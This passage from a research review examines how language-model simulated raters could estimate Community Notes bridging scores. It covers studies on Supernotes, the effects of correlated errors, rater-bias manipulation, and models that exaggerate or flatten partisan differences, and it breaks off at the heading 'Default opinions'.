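For the main experiment, De and colleagues recruited 42 American adults, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Each participant saw 12 posts from a pool of 100, so about five participants saw each post. The Supernote and the best existing note appeared with each post, unlabeled and in random order. Participants preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, they rated the Supernotes 0.76 for helpfulness and the existing notes 0.58.

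Participants also rated ten notes on American politics that had divided real contributors. The researchers used these ratings to place participants on the line of disagreement, which let them calculate proper Community Notes scores. The Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24.

The choice of posts favored the Supernotes, because a post entered the pool only if the simulated jury had scored its Supernote above 0.40 and above the best existing note. The 75.2% success rate therefore covers only cases that the jury had already approved, and the rate for all posts could be lower. Even in these cases, people's ratings gave the Supernotes an average score of 0.32, which is too low for display, so the jury had overestimated them by at least 0.08 on average.

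Part of the overestimate may arise because the jury simulated Community Notes contributors, who choose what to rate, while the participants were paid to rate whatever they saw. The highest of many predicted scores is also likely to be too high, even when the predictions are right on average.

A follow-up experiment separated the benefit of choosing among drafts with a simulated jury from the benefit of merging notes with a language model, which the main experiment could not do. Twenty participants, again evenly split, compared Supernotes on 40 posts with randomly chosen drafts by the same language model. They preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 66%). Since GPT-4o-mini wrote both texts, the advantage must come from the scoring stage.

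That stage includes both the filters and the jury, and a randomly chosen draft did not have to pass the filters. The filters probably explain little of the difference, because invalid links ruled out only 8% of drafts and the language checks removed fewer than 2%. When both texts drew on the same notes, the preference for the Supernote was 59.1%, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 50%.

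De and colleagues give no separate results for left- and right-leaning participants in either experiment, and they calculated Community Notes scores only in the main one. Separate results would be the most useful for assessing bridging in the follow-up, because a preference of 61.5% could mean that both sides liked the jury's choice a little more, or that one side liked it much more and the other was indifferent. The simulated jury clearly helps to find a draft that people prefer, but the evidence that this draft has broader support across the political divide is weaker.

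### Compared with persona prompting

None of these studies runs both methods on the same bridging ratings. The closest comparisons are by Jiang and colleagues and Berdoz and colleagues, and training did better in both. But in one, the difference was about one survey item out of 30, and the other used fairly small models to test prompts containing past answers. Neither shows that a rater-history model would beat a good persona prompt on a current frontier model at predicting whether Republicans find a note helpful.

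Persona prompting needs no past ratings, whereas Gordon and colleagues used more than half a million and De and colleagues used four times as many. Bakker and colleagues used training data from only 1,524 people, and their whole study cost about £46,000. A company could afford that, but writing a prompt is far easier. The argument for personas is much weaker for Community Notes, which already has an archive of ratings.

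The archive of past ratings also determines whom the simulated raters represent. A jury drawn from Community Notes data represents people who volunteer to rate notes, and the positions of more active contributors are better established. Such a jury is better suited to predicting which notes X will display than how ordinary Democrats and Republicans would react.

Models that use rater identifiers handle new raters worst, because they have no data on a new person's identifier. A model that uses learned positions needs some ratings from the new rater, and a short set of divisive notes, like the ten in the Supernotes experiment, may be an easy way to collect them. The reward model of Bakker and colleagues needs only a paragraph of the rater's opinion, and a persona prompt needs only a description of the rater.

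The evidence that trained predictors work on new topics is fairly encouraging. Bakker and colleagues kept whole subject areas out of training and found that people still preferred the system's statements to those of the simpler models by similar margins. People preferred the system's best statement to the other participants' opinions 65% of the time on familiar subjects and 59.5% on new ones. However, these results measure the whole system, not how accurately the reward model predicted individual ratings. The Supernotes test also used notes from after the training data, but many of them probably concerned continuing stories.

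A single rater factor is also limited because it gives a person the same position on every topic. A contributor who sides with the right on taxes and the left on Ukraine ends up somewhere in between, and the network would tend to mispredict their ratings on both. A detailed persona could include both opinions, but it could fail on an issue that arose after the language model was trained, because the training text wouldn't show how the parties lined up on it.

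Both methods may become less accurate when the writing style changes. De and colleagues measured their jury's accuracy on existing notes, then used it to score drafts by GPT-4o-mini. If contributors react differently to polished, machine-written summaries, the network can't learn that from older notes. This could explain the overestimated Supernote scores, but so could the other explanations. General language models were trained on far more styles, but they may overrate text that sounds like an assistant's. Adding human ratings of AI-written notes to the training data would directly help a rater-history model, while correcting a persona is less straightforward.

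Prompting a model with an invented persona protects privacy better than training it on rater histories, which requires records of real people's judgments, often on political subjects. The Community Notes data that De and colleagues used are anonymized, and contributors never have to state a party, but each rater's factor is in effect an estimate of their politics. Representing a rater with two numbers still reveals less than the jury learning interface, which shows a juror's background and all of their past ratings. A model trained on people's own writing may copy it, as happened with tweets in the work of Jiang and colleagues. Consent is also unsettled, because someone who volunteers to rate notes has not necessarily agreed to let a model keep rating on their behalf.

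## Turning simulated ratings into a bridging score

Both kinds of simulated rater produce a list of ratings, which a developer must combine into one bridging score, commonly in one of three ways. In the formulas below, L and R are the average ratings from the left and the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and μ is the baseline.

- The note intercept is (L + R)/2 − μ if left-leaning raters have a rater factor of −1, right-leaning raters have +1, and the calculation leaves out the penalties on large values.
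- The lower group average is the smaller of L and R. Remesh, an online platform for group dialogues, ranks statements this way.
- The product of approval rates is L × R, where L and R are the shares of each group that approve. Polis uses this one.

Suppose 90% of left-leaning raters and 30% of right-leaning raters call a note "helpful", and everyone else calls it "not helpful". The group averages are then 0.9 and 0.3. With a baseline of 0.3, the intercept is 0.30, below the 0.40 that Community Notes requires. The lower group average is also 0.30, and the product of the two averages is 0.27.

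A second note, with averages of 0.5 and 0.4, scores 0.15 by the intercept and 0.40 by the lower group average. The intercept ranks the first note higher because it depends on the two sides' combined approval, so strong support on the left makes up for weak support on the right. The lower group average ranks the second note higher because extra approval on the more favorable side adds nothing. The product is a compromise between the two, since it rises with approval on either side, but for the first note a small gain on the right raises it three times as much as an equal gain on the left.

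The intercept still keeps a larger group from outvoting a smaller one. If 90 raters came from the left and 10 from the right, the first note's plain average would rise to 0.84, but its intercept would stay at 0.30.

On real votes, the choice between the lower group average and the product may matter little. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) used the lower approval rate to score statements from four Polis datasets and found that it closely tracked the product. They preferred it to a formula that also rewards shared disapproval, which would give a score of 0.82 to a statement that 90% of each group rejects.

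The differences grow with the number of groups. Five groups with 80% approval each give a product of 0.33, while their lowest approval rate is 0.80. According to The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, a single small group united against a comment can keep the comment's product low even if every other group supports it.

But the lowest group approval rate is sensitive to prediction errors. If ten groups each have a true approval rate of 70% and the estimates typically miss by 10 percentage points, the lowest estimate will average about 55%. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, faced this problem in a 2024 project with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Participants could not vote on every statement, so Remesh inferred the missing votes. One wrong prediction for a demographic subgroup could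 exclude a statement that bridged the main divide. The team therefore kept statements that did well on either the lowest group rate or a version of the Community Notes score. Collective statements written from these then went to a final human vote.

### How simulation errors change the result

Simulated raters can get the first note wrong in several ways. The table shows four of them, with the baseline and rater factors unchanged.

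| Ratings | Left | Right | Partisan gap | Note intercept | Lower group average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Gap halved evenly | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Right too agreeable | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Left too critical | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Both too favorable | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

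If the simulation moves both sides equally toward the middle, the errors cancel and the intercept stays at 0.30. But the lower group average rises from 0.30 to 0.45, because it depends only on the right, whose approval the simulation overestimates. If the simulation overestimates only the right's approval, the intercept rises to 0.45 and the note wrongly passes. The harm depends on both the error and the scoring rule, because the intercept is off by the average of the two sides' errors, while the lower group average is off by the error on the less favorable side.

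The partisan gap alone isn't enough to tell which of these has happened. Three of the simulations have the same gap of 0.30, but their intercepts are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45. The last simulation reproduces the real gap and still raises the note to the threshold, which might happen if both personas overrated calm, well-sourced writing. A developer should therefore compare each side's simulated average with the real one.

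An error that affects every note in the same way can still change which one scores highest. The second note should score 0.40 and the first 0.30 if each is scored by its lower group average. If the simulation halves the gap between the groups on both notes, the second scores 0.425 and the first scores 0.45, so a system that chooses among drafts would pick the first note, which is more divisive.

The intercept also requires a position for each rater, which a persona prompt does not supply. If the simulated conservatives in the example belonged at +0.5 instead of +1, the same ratings would give an intercept of 0.20. Supernotes avoids this problem by taking its jurors' positions from real rating histories. The intercept can also rise when a note receives an additional "not helpful" rating, as *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) shows. The other two scores are easier to use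 with personas because they need only a group label for each rater.

### Why a hundred simulated raters are not a hundred opinions

Simulating another rater costs little, so it is tempting to reduce errors by adding more of them. This works well only if the raters make different mistakes. If n raters' errors are equally large and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent raters:

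effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 raters and a correlation of ρ = 0.2, the effective number of raters is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. Adding more raters hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here.

| Simulated raters | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

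The difference is large enough to change whether the first note passes. Suppose the left's average is correct, 100 simulated raters represent the right, and each of their ratings is typically off by 0.4. The note wrongly passes if the right's average is too high by at least 0.20. If the errors were independent, that average would typically be off by 0.04, and the note would almost never pass. With a correlation of 0.2 between errors, the average would typically be off by 0.18, and the note would pass about one time in seven, assuming normally distributed errors. The formula also leaves out any consistent bias, which adding more raters cannot remove.

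The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. A developer can estimate the real one by comparing simulated ratings with human ratings and checking how often the simulated raters err in the same direction on the same note. Their errors are probably correlated to some degree because the raters usually share a language model, a prompt template and a representation of the text.

Dong and colleagues encountered this lack of variety when they used simulated raters to measure how ambiguous a policy is. In early tests, a bare persona prompt produced a narrow range of answers. They then had the model generate identities in opposing pairs, such as a university administrator and a student activist, and write a paragraph about each person's values before judging anything. They note that newly generated raters still tend to resemble earlier ones. Their policy rankings stabilized well before they had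 used all 30 raters, but they point out that rankings can be stable within one pool of raters even if that pool doesn't represent the wider population. Simulated and human scores for 20 university speech policies had a moderate rank correlation of 0.48.

Treating simulated raters as independent can also defeat safeguards against small samples. Before multiplying the groups' approval rates, Polis adds one approval and two votes to each group's totals, which pulls each rate toward one half, most strongly when votes are few. Five approvals out of five become 6/7, or 0.86, and 100 out of 100 become 101/102, or 0.99. If 100 simulated raters provide only as much information as about five independent raters, the estimate should be closer to 0.86 than to 0.99.

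The error in the intercept also depends on how the two sides' errors are correlated. They add up if the simulated left and right tend to overrate the same notes, and partly cancel if one side tends to overrate notes that the other underrates. Simulating both sides with one language model makes shared errors more likely, but using a different model for each side could create one-sided errors like those in the table.

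### Artificial ratings in the real algorithm

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran artificial ratings through the code that X publishes. They generated the ratings with a formula instead of a language model, so their study tests the scoring algorithm but not how well a model imitates people.

Each artificial rater had a true leniency and political position, and each note had a true helpfulness and political slant. The formula converted these into ratings, with some randomness. The researchers tuned it to match the mix of ratings on X, where 59.6% are "helpful", 37.4% "not helpful" and 3.0% "somewhat helpful". They then compared the notes that the algorithm published with those whose true intercept and factor met the display thresholds.

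In a small test, 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes. The main tests had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, spread as unevenly as they are on X. The table gives the results when every rater was honest.

| Error rate | Everyone rates every note | Ratings spread as on X |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression: helpful notes that stay unpublished | 1.3% | Mostly above 40%, at worst above 80% |
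| Pollution: published notes that are unhelpful | 7.0% | At worst almost 80% |
| Infiltration: unhelpful notes that get published | 2.7% | Rarely above 20% |
| Waste: unpublished notes that are helpful | 0.5% | Rarely above 20% |

Suppression was worst when raters varied greatly in leniency, and pollution was worst when the notes were highly polarized. Both increased when raters preferred to rate notes from their own side and decreased when they preferred to rate notes from the other side.

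These results offer some support for adding simulated raters. Because they can rate every note regardless of who wrote it, they could fill in missing ratings and counteract people's preference for their own side's notes. However, the small test also used a narrower range of note quality, so the number of ratings may not explain the whole difference. The test's raters were also independent apart from their known positions and leniency, so filling in the missing ratings with one model's correlated guesses would probably help much less.

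Truong and colleagues also added bad raters, who reversed their usual judgments on notes that deserved to be published. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. When bad raters targeted only notes with one political slant, suppressing all the helpful notes on that side took about 20% of raters, and notes on the other side were almost unaffected. Suppressing 90% of the targeted notes could take between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarized the raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

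Ordinary simulated raters would do less damage than these because their errors would not be concentrated on the best notes. They are also more likely to be too agreeable, which would get more unhelpful notes published. The 5% to 20% range is therefore not a safe limit for simulated raters, or a point at which they would necessarily break the system, but it does show that a minority with a shared error can control the outcome, and that an error about one side's notes can leave the other side's results looking normal.

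Simulated raters could quickly become a large minority. The average note in the main tests had about 92 ratings, so 13 simulated raters who rated everything would supply 12% of all ratings. Community Notes filters out raters who contradict its verdicts. In the tests, this filter caught most of the indiscriminate bad raters while they were few, but it failed when they reached around 12%, because they then had enough influence to change the verdicts used to judge them. A large group of simulated raters could escape the filter in the same way.

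### Raters without a history count as neutral

Another problem is that Community Notes treats a simulated rater with no past ratings as politically neutral until it has rated enough notes to establish a position. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the penalty on large factors pulls a new rater's position toward zero. Yet the newcomer's ratings count in full toward the note's intercept.

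Suppose five established raters from each side give the first note its averages of 0.9 and 0.3, and ten simulated liberals then rate it 0.9 on average. If the algorithm places the simulated liberals at their correct position of −1, the intercept stays at 0.30. If it places them at zero, it treats their approval as neutral support, and the intercept rises to 0.45. Adding five simulated raters from each side instead would keep the intercept at 0.30, so a balanced jury avoids this error as long as its ratings are accurate.

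A developer could first have each simulated rater rate a large set of old notes, which would give the algorithm a rating history. But simulated conservatives who are too agreeable would probably rate the old notes that way too, and the algorithm could again place them too close to zero. Fixing the raters' positions in advance avoids this, though the developer then has to justify those positions.

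Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings closely follow note quality. Their model estimates how closely each person's ratings do so after removing the effects of leniency and politics. They tested the model on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. For notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy. But they measured accuracy against each model's own later estimates, so a model that quickly settled on a wrong score would also do well. In separate tests on artificial data with known note quality, the new model's estimates were more accurate than the current model's.

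This approach could reduce the influence of poor simulated raters. The weights are most reliable for people with long histories. Estimates from two halves of a person's ratings correlated at 0.33 for people with 20 to 50 ratings and at 0.89 for those with at least 500. A simulated rater can produce 500 ratings of old notes almost immediately. Rewarding consistency alone would be a mistake, because Goyal and colleagues found that it gives more weight to extreme partisans, whose ratings are easy to predict. It would also give more weight to a persona that always gives the same answer.

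Weighting raters individually doesn't correct for correlated errors. The argument for the new model's efficiency assumes that raters' errors are independent, so 100 simulated raters with normal weights would count as 100 people even if they provided only as much information as five. A developer could correct for this by capping the jury's combined weight at its effective number of independent raters.

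New raters also start with normal weight under the proposed model. Goyal and colleagues mention starting everyone at zero instead, so that raters have to earn their influence. They expect this to resist manipulation better but to need more ratings at first. That need would be a small problem for simulated raters, since they can build up a record on old notes before they rate new ones.

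## How closely simulated partisans match the real gap between groups

The errors in the scoring examples above were invented. Finding the real ones means having people and models rate the same texts, and researchers can then compare the results in four ways that are easy to confuse:

- The direction of the partisan gap is right if the simulated left and right disagree the same way round as real partisans do.
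- The size of the gap is right if they disagree by the same amount.
- The spread is right if simulated members of one party differ among themselves as much as real members do.
- The pattern is right if the simulated gap is wide on the texts that really divide people and narrow on the others.

Bridging depends most on the pattern, which a simulator can miss even if it gets everything else right. Suppose there are four notes, all correcting claims by Republican politicians. The table shows the share of each side that calls each note helpful, and the note intercept calculated using the simplified formula with a baseline of 0.3.

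| Note | Real left | Real right | Real intercept | Simulated left | Simulated right | Simulated intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The real and simulated averages are identical, at 0.85 on the left and 0.50 on the right, a gap of 0.35. The spread within each party is also the same, because the simulation only swaps the right's approval of A with that of B, and of C with that of D. But at the 0.40 threshold, real raters would pass A and C, while simulated raters would pass B and D. A less contrived simulator might give every note the average ratings, in which case each note would score 0.375 and none would pass.

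A simulator can easily get the direction of the gap right because the party label and the subject of the note usually indicate it. On average, conservatives will rate corrections of Republican politicians lower than liberals will. A bridging score favors notes that break this pattern, and to find them a simulator has to capture why conservatives accepted one note and rejected another. The reason might be the source, the tone, or how much the claim matters to the party.

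### Accuracy ratings of political headlines

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) tested whether language models match the direction and size of effects in human ratings of texts. For the human data, 522 Americans recruited through the survey site Prolific rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Of these, 278 rated the headlines without guidance, and the other 244 also saw a label from an AI system, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate".

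Hoq and Weninger turned each rating into a prompt that gave the participant's political affiliation, any known details such as age, gender and education, the headline, and the label if the person had seen one. The prompt did not mention which side the headline favored. The model, which had no training on the task, replied with one whole number. Hoq and Weninger ran the same regression on the human and simulated ratings to estimate how far people's ratings of partisan headlines fell below their ratings of neutral ones.

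| Raters | Headlines favoring own side | Headlines favoring other side | Ingroup-outgroup gap | Share of human gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.701 | −1.200 | 0.499 | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.969 | −1.400 | 0.431 | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.626 | −0.807 | 0.181 | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.003 | 0.005 | About 0 | 0% |

People trusted neutral headlines most and the other side's headlines least. The ingroup-outgroup gap is how much higher they rated their own side's headlines than the other side's. When there are equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and equal numbers of headlines favoring each, this gap equals the average partisan gap on those headlines, counted as positive when the favored side rated the headline higher and negative when the other side did.

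GPT-5.2 came close to the gap between human partisans' ratings. Gemma got the direction right but only about a third of the size, and the party assigned to Llama had almost no effect on how it rated any of the headlines. A result from one model is therefore weak evidence of how another will perform. The three models differ in size, age and developer, and this comparison can't show which of these matters.

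GPT-5.2 matched the gap between the two sides more closely than it matched the ratings behind that gap. Compared with neutral headlines, it marked down the participants' own side by 0.27 points more than people did, and the other side by 0.20 points more. These errors nearly cancel when one side's rating is subtracted from the other's to get the gap, but they remain in a note intercept, which averages them. The average error is small in this case, about 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale that Community Notes uses.

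But the human gap is also small on that scale, at 0.05, so matching it is weak evidence that a model could reproduce the thirty-point divide that Wojcik and colleagues found over notes. Hoq and Weninger give no margins of error for the gaps, so GPT-5.2's true match could be perfect, or it could be worse than the reported 86%.

Llama, the model that ignored party, gave far too much weight to the credibility labels. For people, having a label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in ratings that the regression's other terms left unexplained. The figure was 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and 16.8% for Llama.

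Hoq and Weninger also checked individual headlines, measuring how much the label changed each political group's rating rather than which headlines divided the groups. Across 63 combinations of headline, affiliation and label, the simulated changes correlated with the human ones at 0.86 for GPT-5.2, 0.85 for Gemma and 0.72 for Llama. Llama reached 0.72 with no partisan gap, so a high correlation here doesn't show that a model can predict what partisans disagree about. A model could do well just by raising ratings for "Accurate" and lowering them for "Inaccurate".

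The researchers did not test the spread of ratings within each group. They set the temperature to zero, so a model gave the same rating whenever the profile, headline and label were the same. Two simulated conservatives could rate the same headline and label differently only if their listed demographics differed.

Testing the pattern properly requires many more people. Suppose 90 liberals and 90 conservatives rate a headline, and ratings within each group typically vary by 3 points on the 0-to-10 scale. The measured gap would typically be off by about 0.45 points, nearly as much as the average gap Hoq and Weninger found. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take 1,800 people on each side. If the true gaps varied by about 0.5 from headline to headline, even a perfect simulator's gaps would correlate at only about 0.74 with those measured from 90 people per side. A researcher who reports a modest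 correlation also needs to report how well two halves of the human sample agree with each other.

### Softer wording that only the models noticed

A simulator can also get the pattern wrong by reacting to features of a text that real partisans ignore. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, took ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel, and had OpenAI's o3-mini replace emotional words with milder ones. In one, Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became his "criticism" of it. In April 2025, 176 Republicans rated the ten headlines, each in a randomly chosen version. The researchers then had o3-mini answer as 176 simulated Republicans, each with one participant's age, gender, race and attitude scores.

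Softening the wording raised simulated Republicans' ratings of trustworthiness by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale, and their openness to the article's perspective by 0.29. Among real Republicans the changes were 0.05 and 0.04, neither distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 all overestimated the effect. A developer who used any of them to choose between the two versions would have picked the softer one, though it had no detectable effect on real Republicans' ratings.

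Having already seen a topic in the news affected real readers' ratings much more than simulated ones. Real readers who were one standard deviation more familiar with the topic rated the headline 0.87 points more trustworthy. In the o3-mini simulation the difference was 0.03, even though each prompt included the real participant's familiarity with each headline.

The simulated ratings also varied less, so the simulation's estimate looked more precise even though it was wrong. With the same number of ratings, the 95% confidence interval for the change in trustworthiness ran from −0.07 to 0.17 for people and from 0.23 to 0.32 for o3-mini.

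In a second experiment, o3-mini rewrote the headlines more thoroughly, in a style meant to suit conservatives. This time, real conservatives did find them more trustworthy. The simulations mostly matched the direction of the effects but overstated some of them. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and o3 also predicted that liberals would react badly to the rewritten headlines, but real liberals did not. Someone relying on these three models would have wrongly concluded that the rewrites gained approval on one side by losing it on the other.

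### Too little disagreement within groups

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues gave an early warning that simulated survey answers vary too little. They also found that the answers changed with the wording of the prompt and when they ran it. Models have improved since, but their answers still vary too little.

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, whose tests included GPT-5.4, compares simulated and real answers to the World Values Survey. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was only 23% to 24% of the real figure, and it was too low on every question. On seven questions about ethical norms and one about immigration, every simulated person gave the same answer. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports a spread of 24% to 59% of the human value on a typical question, depending on the model. None of the models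 it tested predicted a particular person's answers better than a prediction based on how often other people gave each answer.

However, total variation can look nearly right when its parts are wrong. *Answering the persona, not the person* built 14,000 simulated people from real respondents to the European Social Survey and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions. It measured how much of the variation the profile explained, with total human variance set to 1. The models' other figures in the table are calculated from the share of each model's own variance that the profile explained, which was 69.5% for Gemini and 73.1% for GPT-5-mini.

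| Source of the answers | Variance explained by the profile | Variance among people with similar profiles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

The total variation in Gemini's simulated ratings is only 11% below that in human ratings, but too much of it is between different kinds of people and too little is among similar people. Running the same prompts again added little of the missing variation, since the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the raters' profiles left unexplained.

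Too little spread within each group can also inflate Cohen's d, as it did with the GPT-4o life-story personas, so a developer should check the raw gap and the spread separately.

### Exaggerated partisans

Simulated partisans can also be far more partisan than the people they represent. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,186 real X users with data from the 2024 US presidential election. Six models, a larger and a smaller one from each of the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families, replied to the same posts as the real users had. One version of the prompt gave only the user's political leaning, as a number from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The other gave the user's usernames, profile text and 30 of their tweets. An automated classifier then labeled each reply as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral.

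Given only the number, DeepSeek wrote pro-Republican replies for Republican users about 45% of the time. With the tweets, the share rose to 95%. For users whose own posts were neutral on balance, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

A 95% match may not mean high fidelity, because real Republicans often post things that support neither party. Nudo and colleagues counted users as Republican if their average score was above 0.25, so someone with 15 pro-Republican tweets and 35 neutral ones would qualify with a score of 0.30. If a simulation of that person takes the party's side in nearly every reply, it exaggerates how partisan they are.

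The models also exaggerated the users' style. About 96% of real tweets had no hashtag, but when DeepSeek was given users' tweets, it used some partisan hashtags, such as #MAGA, 10 to 15 times as often as people did. The larger Gemini model was an exception, and with the tweets in its prompt it came closest to the users' real political output.

Nudo and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to training, in which slogans and party labels help predict the surrounding words. They did not test this explanation, and the prompt also matters, because the same models behaved differently with and without the tweets. The thirty tweets came from an election dataset, so they are a concentrated sample of someone's partisanship. The prompt then included the instruction to reply "according to your profile", which makes politics the obvious thing to express.

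Contrasting two groups can have a similar effect. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models that are now old to place the Democratic and Republican parties on issues from an American election survey. The models exaggerated the parties' positions compared both with where supporters placed themselves and with where human respondents placed the parties. In one formula that Jeoung and colleagues use, the predicted average for a group is

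predicted average = own average + γ × (own average − other group's average)

where γ is the degree of exaggeration. If Republicans really average 4.8 on a seven-point scale, Democrats average 3.0 and γ is 0.5, the predictions are 5.7 and 2.1, and the gap doubles from 1.8 to 3.6.

A proposed explanation for the models' exaggeration of partisan differences is representativeness, the habit of judging a group by whatever sets it apart. If 10% of Republicans and 2% of Democrats hold some extreme view, it is five times as common among Republicans and can come to seem typical of them, although 90% of them do not hold it. Part of the measured exaggeration may reflect a real difference, however, because a party can take stronger positions than its supporters. Warning the models about the bias reduced it but did not remove it.

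The task therefore seems to affect which error is more visible. When a model is given a short profile and a fixed scale, it tends to give the typical answer for that profile, and the differences between similar people disappear. When it writes in a partisan's voice or contrasts two parties, it tends to emphasize whatever distinguishes the party. Both can happen at once because models tend to rely on the profile detail closest in meaning to the question, as *Answering the persona, not the person* reports. When the researchers removed the most influential detail, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

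A prompt that describes a "conservative Republican" and then shows a note about a Republican politician supplies this kind of detail. Simulated raters could therefore overstate the gap on notes that mention a party and miss it on notes that divide people for reasons the text doesn't reveal. These errors might cancel out and leave the average gap accurate.

### A new stance with the same arguments

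A simulated partisan may take the same side as real partisans but for different reasons. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) examined this using public comments on proposed US federal regulations. They had five models, three from OpenAI (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5) and two from Meta's Llama 3 family, comment on the proposals in 558 cases. The models wrote first without a persona and then as each of seven kinds of commenter, including labor unions, industry and individual citizens. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' points with similar points in real comments and judged whether the two points in each pair were equivalent, opposed or neither.

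When a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, changing the model's persona could move their rate of agreement by 20 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5 agreed with real union comments 76% of the time when it wrote as a government body and 51% when it wrote as an individual.

The arguments changed much less. Writing as a union, for example, did little to make a model raise the arguments real unions made. The models' points matched real comments from the persona's own group only 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as expected by chance, compared with 1.03 to 1.07 times for other groups. About three quarters of the unions' points were about safety, compared with only 6% of the models' points.

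Adding personas raised the share of real arguments that GPT-5 covered from 38% to 60%, but mainly because GPT-5 wrote far more in total across seven personas than it did without one. The share of its points that at least one real commenter had also made rose only from 18% to 20%.

The agreement rates are less certain than the results about which arguments came up. When Spangher and colleagues had four other models check a sample of the pairs that GPT-4o-mini had labeled as opposing, those models confirmed only 18% to 33% of them. The persona prompts were simple, and more detailed ones might produce better arguments.

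The personas were interest groups that wrote comments instead of giving ratings. But raters also have reasons, even if they don't write them down. Suppose simulated conservatives object to notes with a harsh tone, while real conservatives object to notes that cite a newspaper they distrust. Both groups might reject half of all notes, but they would not reject the same notes.

### How far survey results carry over to ratings

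Of this evidence, only the two headline studies concern ratings of texts, and neither asked about helpfulness, which is what Community Notes raters judge. The results on spread and party positions come from survey questions, and those on exaggerated X users and comments on regulations concern writing.

Simulated partisans probably vary too little in their ratings of notes, as they do in their survey answers. The apparent cause is that the model gives a typical answer for each profile, and this does not depend on whether the question is about immigration or a note. The narrow confidence intervals in the headline experiment also suggest too little variation. The problem may be worst for notes that look obviously good, because simulated people in the World Values Survey comparison were unanimous mostly on questions about right and wrong, where a model may treat one answer as correct.

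The size of the partisan gap on one task is a poor guide to its size on another. Party usually predicts an opinion on health insurance better than it predicts whether someone finds a headline accurate, so a model tuned to reproduce survey gaps could overstate the gaps in ratings. A model that exaggerates partisan differences in written replies also may not exaggerate them in ratings. In Hoq and Weninger's test, none of the three models exaggerated the average partisan gap, and two clearly understated it.

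Survey results are the weakest evidence of whether a model can predict which notes will divide partisans. Surveys mostly cover long-running issues, and the parties' positions on these appear throughout the model's training data, whereas a note may address a claim posted that morning. A model that places both parties correctly on immigration may still be unable to tell which of ten notes about immigration will divide readers. Testing this requires partisans' ratings of the notes themselves. The comparison also needs separate results for each party, because an average like the ingroup-outgroup gap can hide the fact that a model simulates one side well and the other badly.

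## Why one side may be simulated better than the other

An error in simulating only one side would still distort a bridging score, moving the note intercept by half the size of the error. Language models tend to give left-leaning answers to political questions, but this does not by itself show that they simulate conservatives badly. The opinions a model gives by default are distinct from how far its answers move when a prompt assigns it an identity, and from how close those answers then come to the ratings of real people in that group.

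Suppose liberals give a note an average rating of 0.8 and conservatives give it 0.3, and two models both rate it 0.8 by default. When told to answer as a conservative, one model gives 0.3 and the other gives 0. The first matches the conservative average, while the second moves too far. Their identical default ratings would not have revealed this difference.

The suspicion that models simulate one side better goes back at least to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which compared models' answers with Pew Research Center surveys. Leading models of the time matched the opinions of educated, liberal Americans more closely than those of the general public. Those models are now outdated, but researchers still use the same measure, the Wasserstein distance. It is the average distance answers would have to move along the scale to turn one group's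 distribution into another's, so identical distributions have a distance of zero.

### Default opinions

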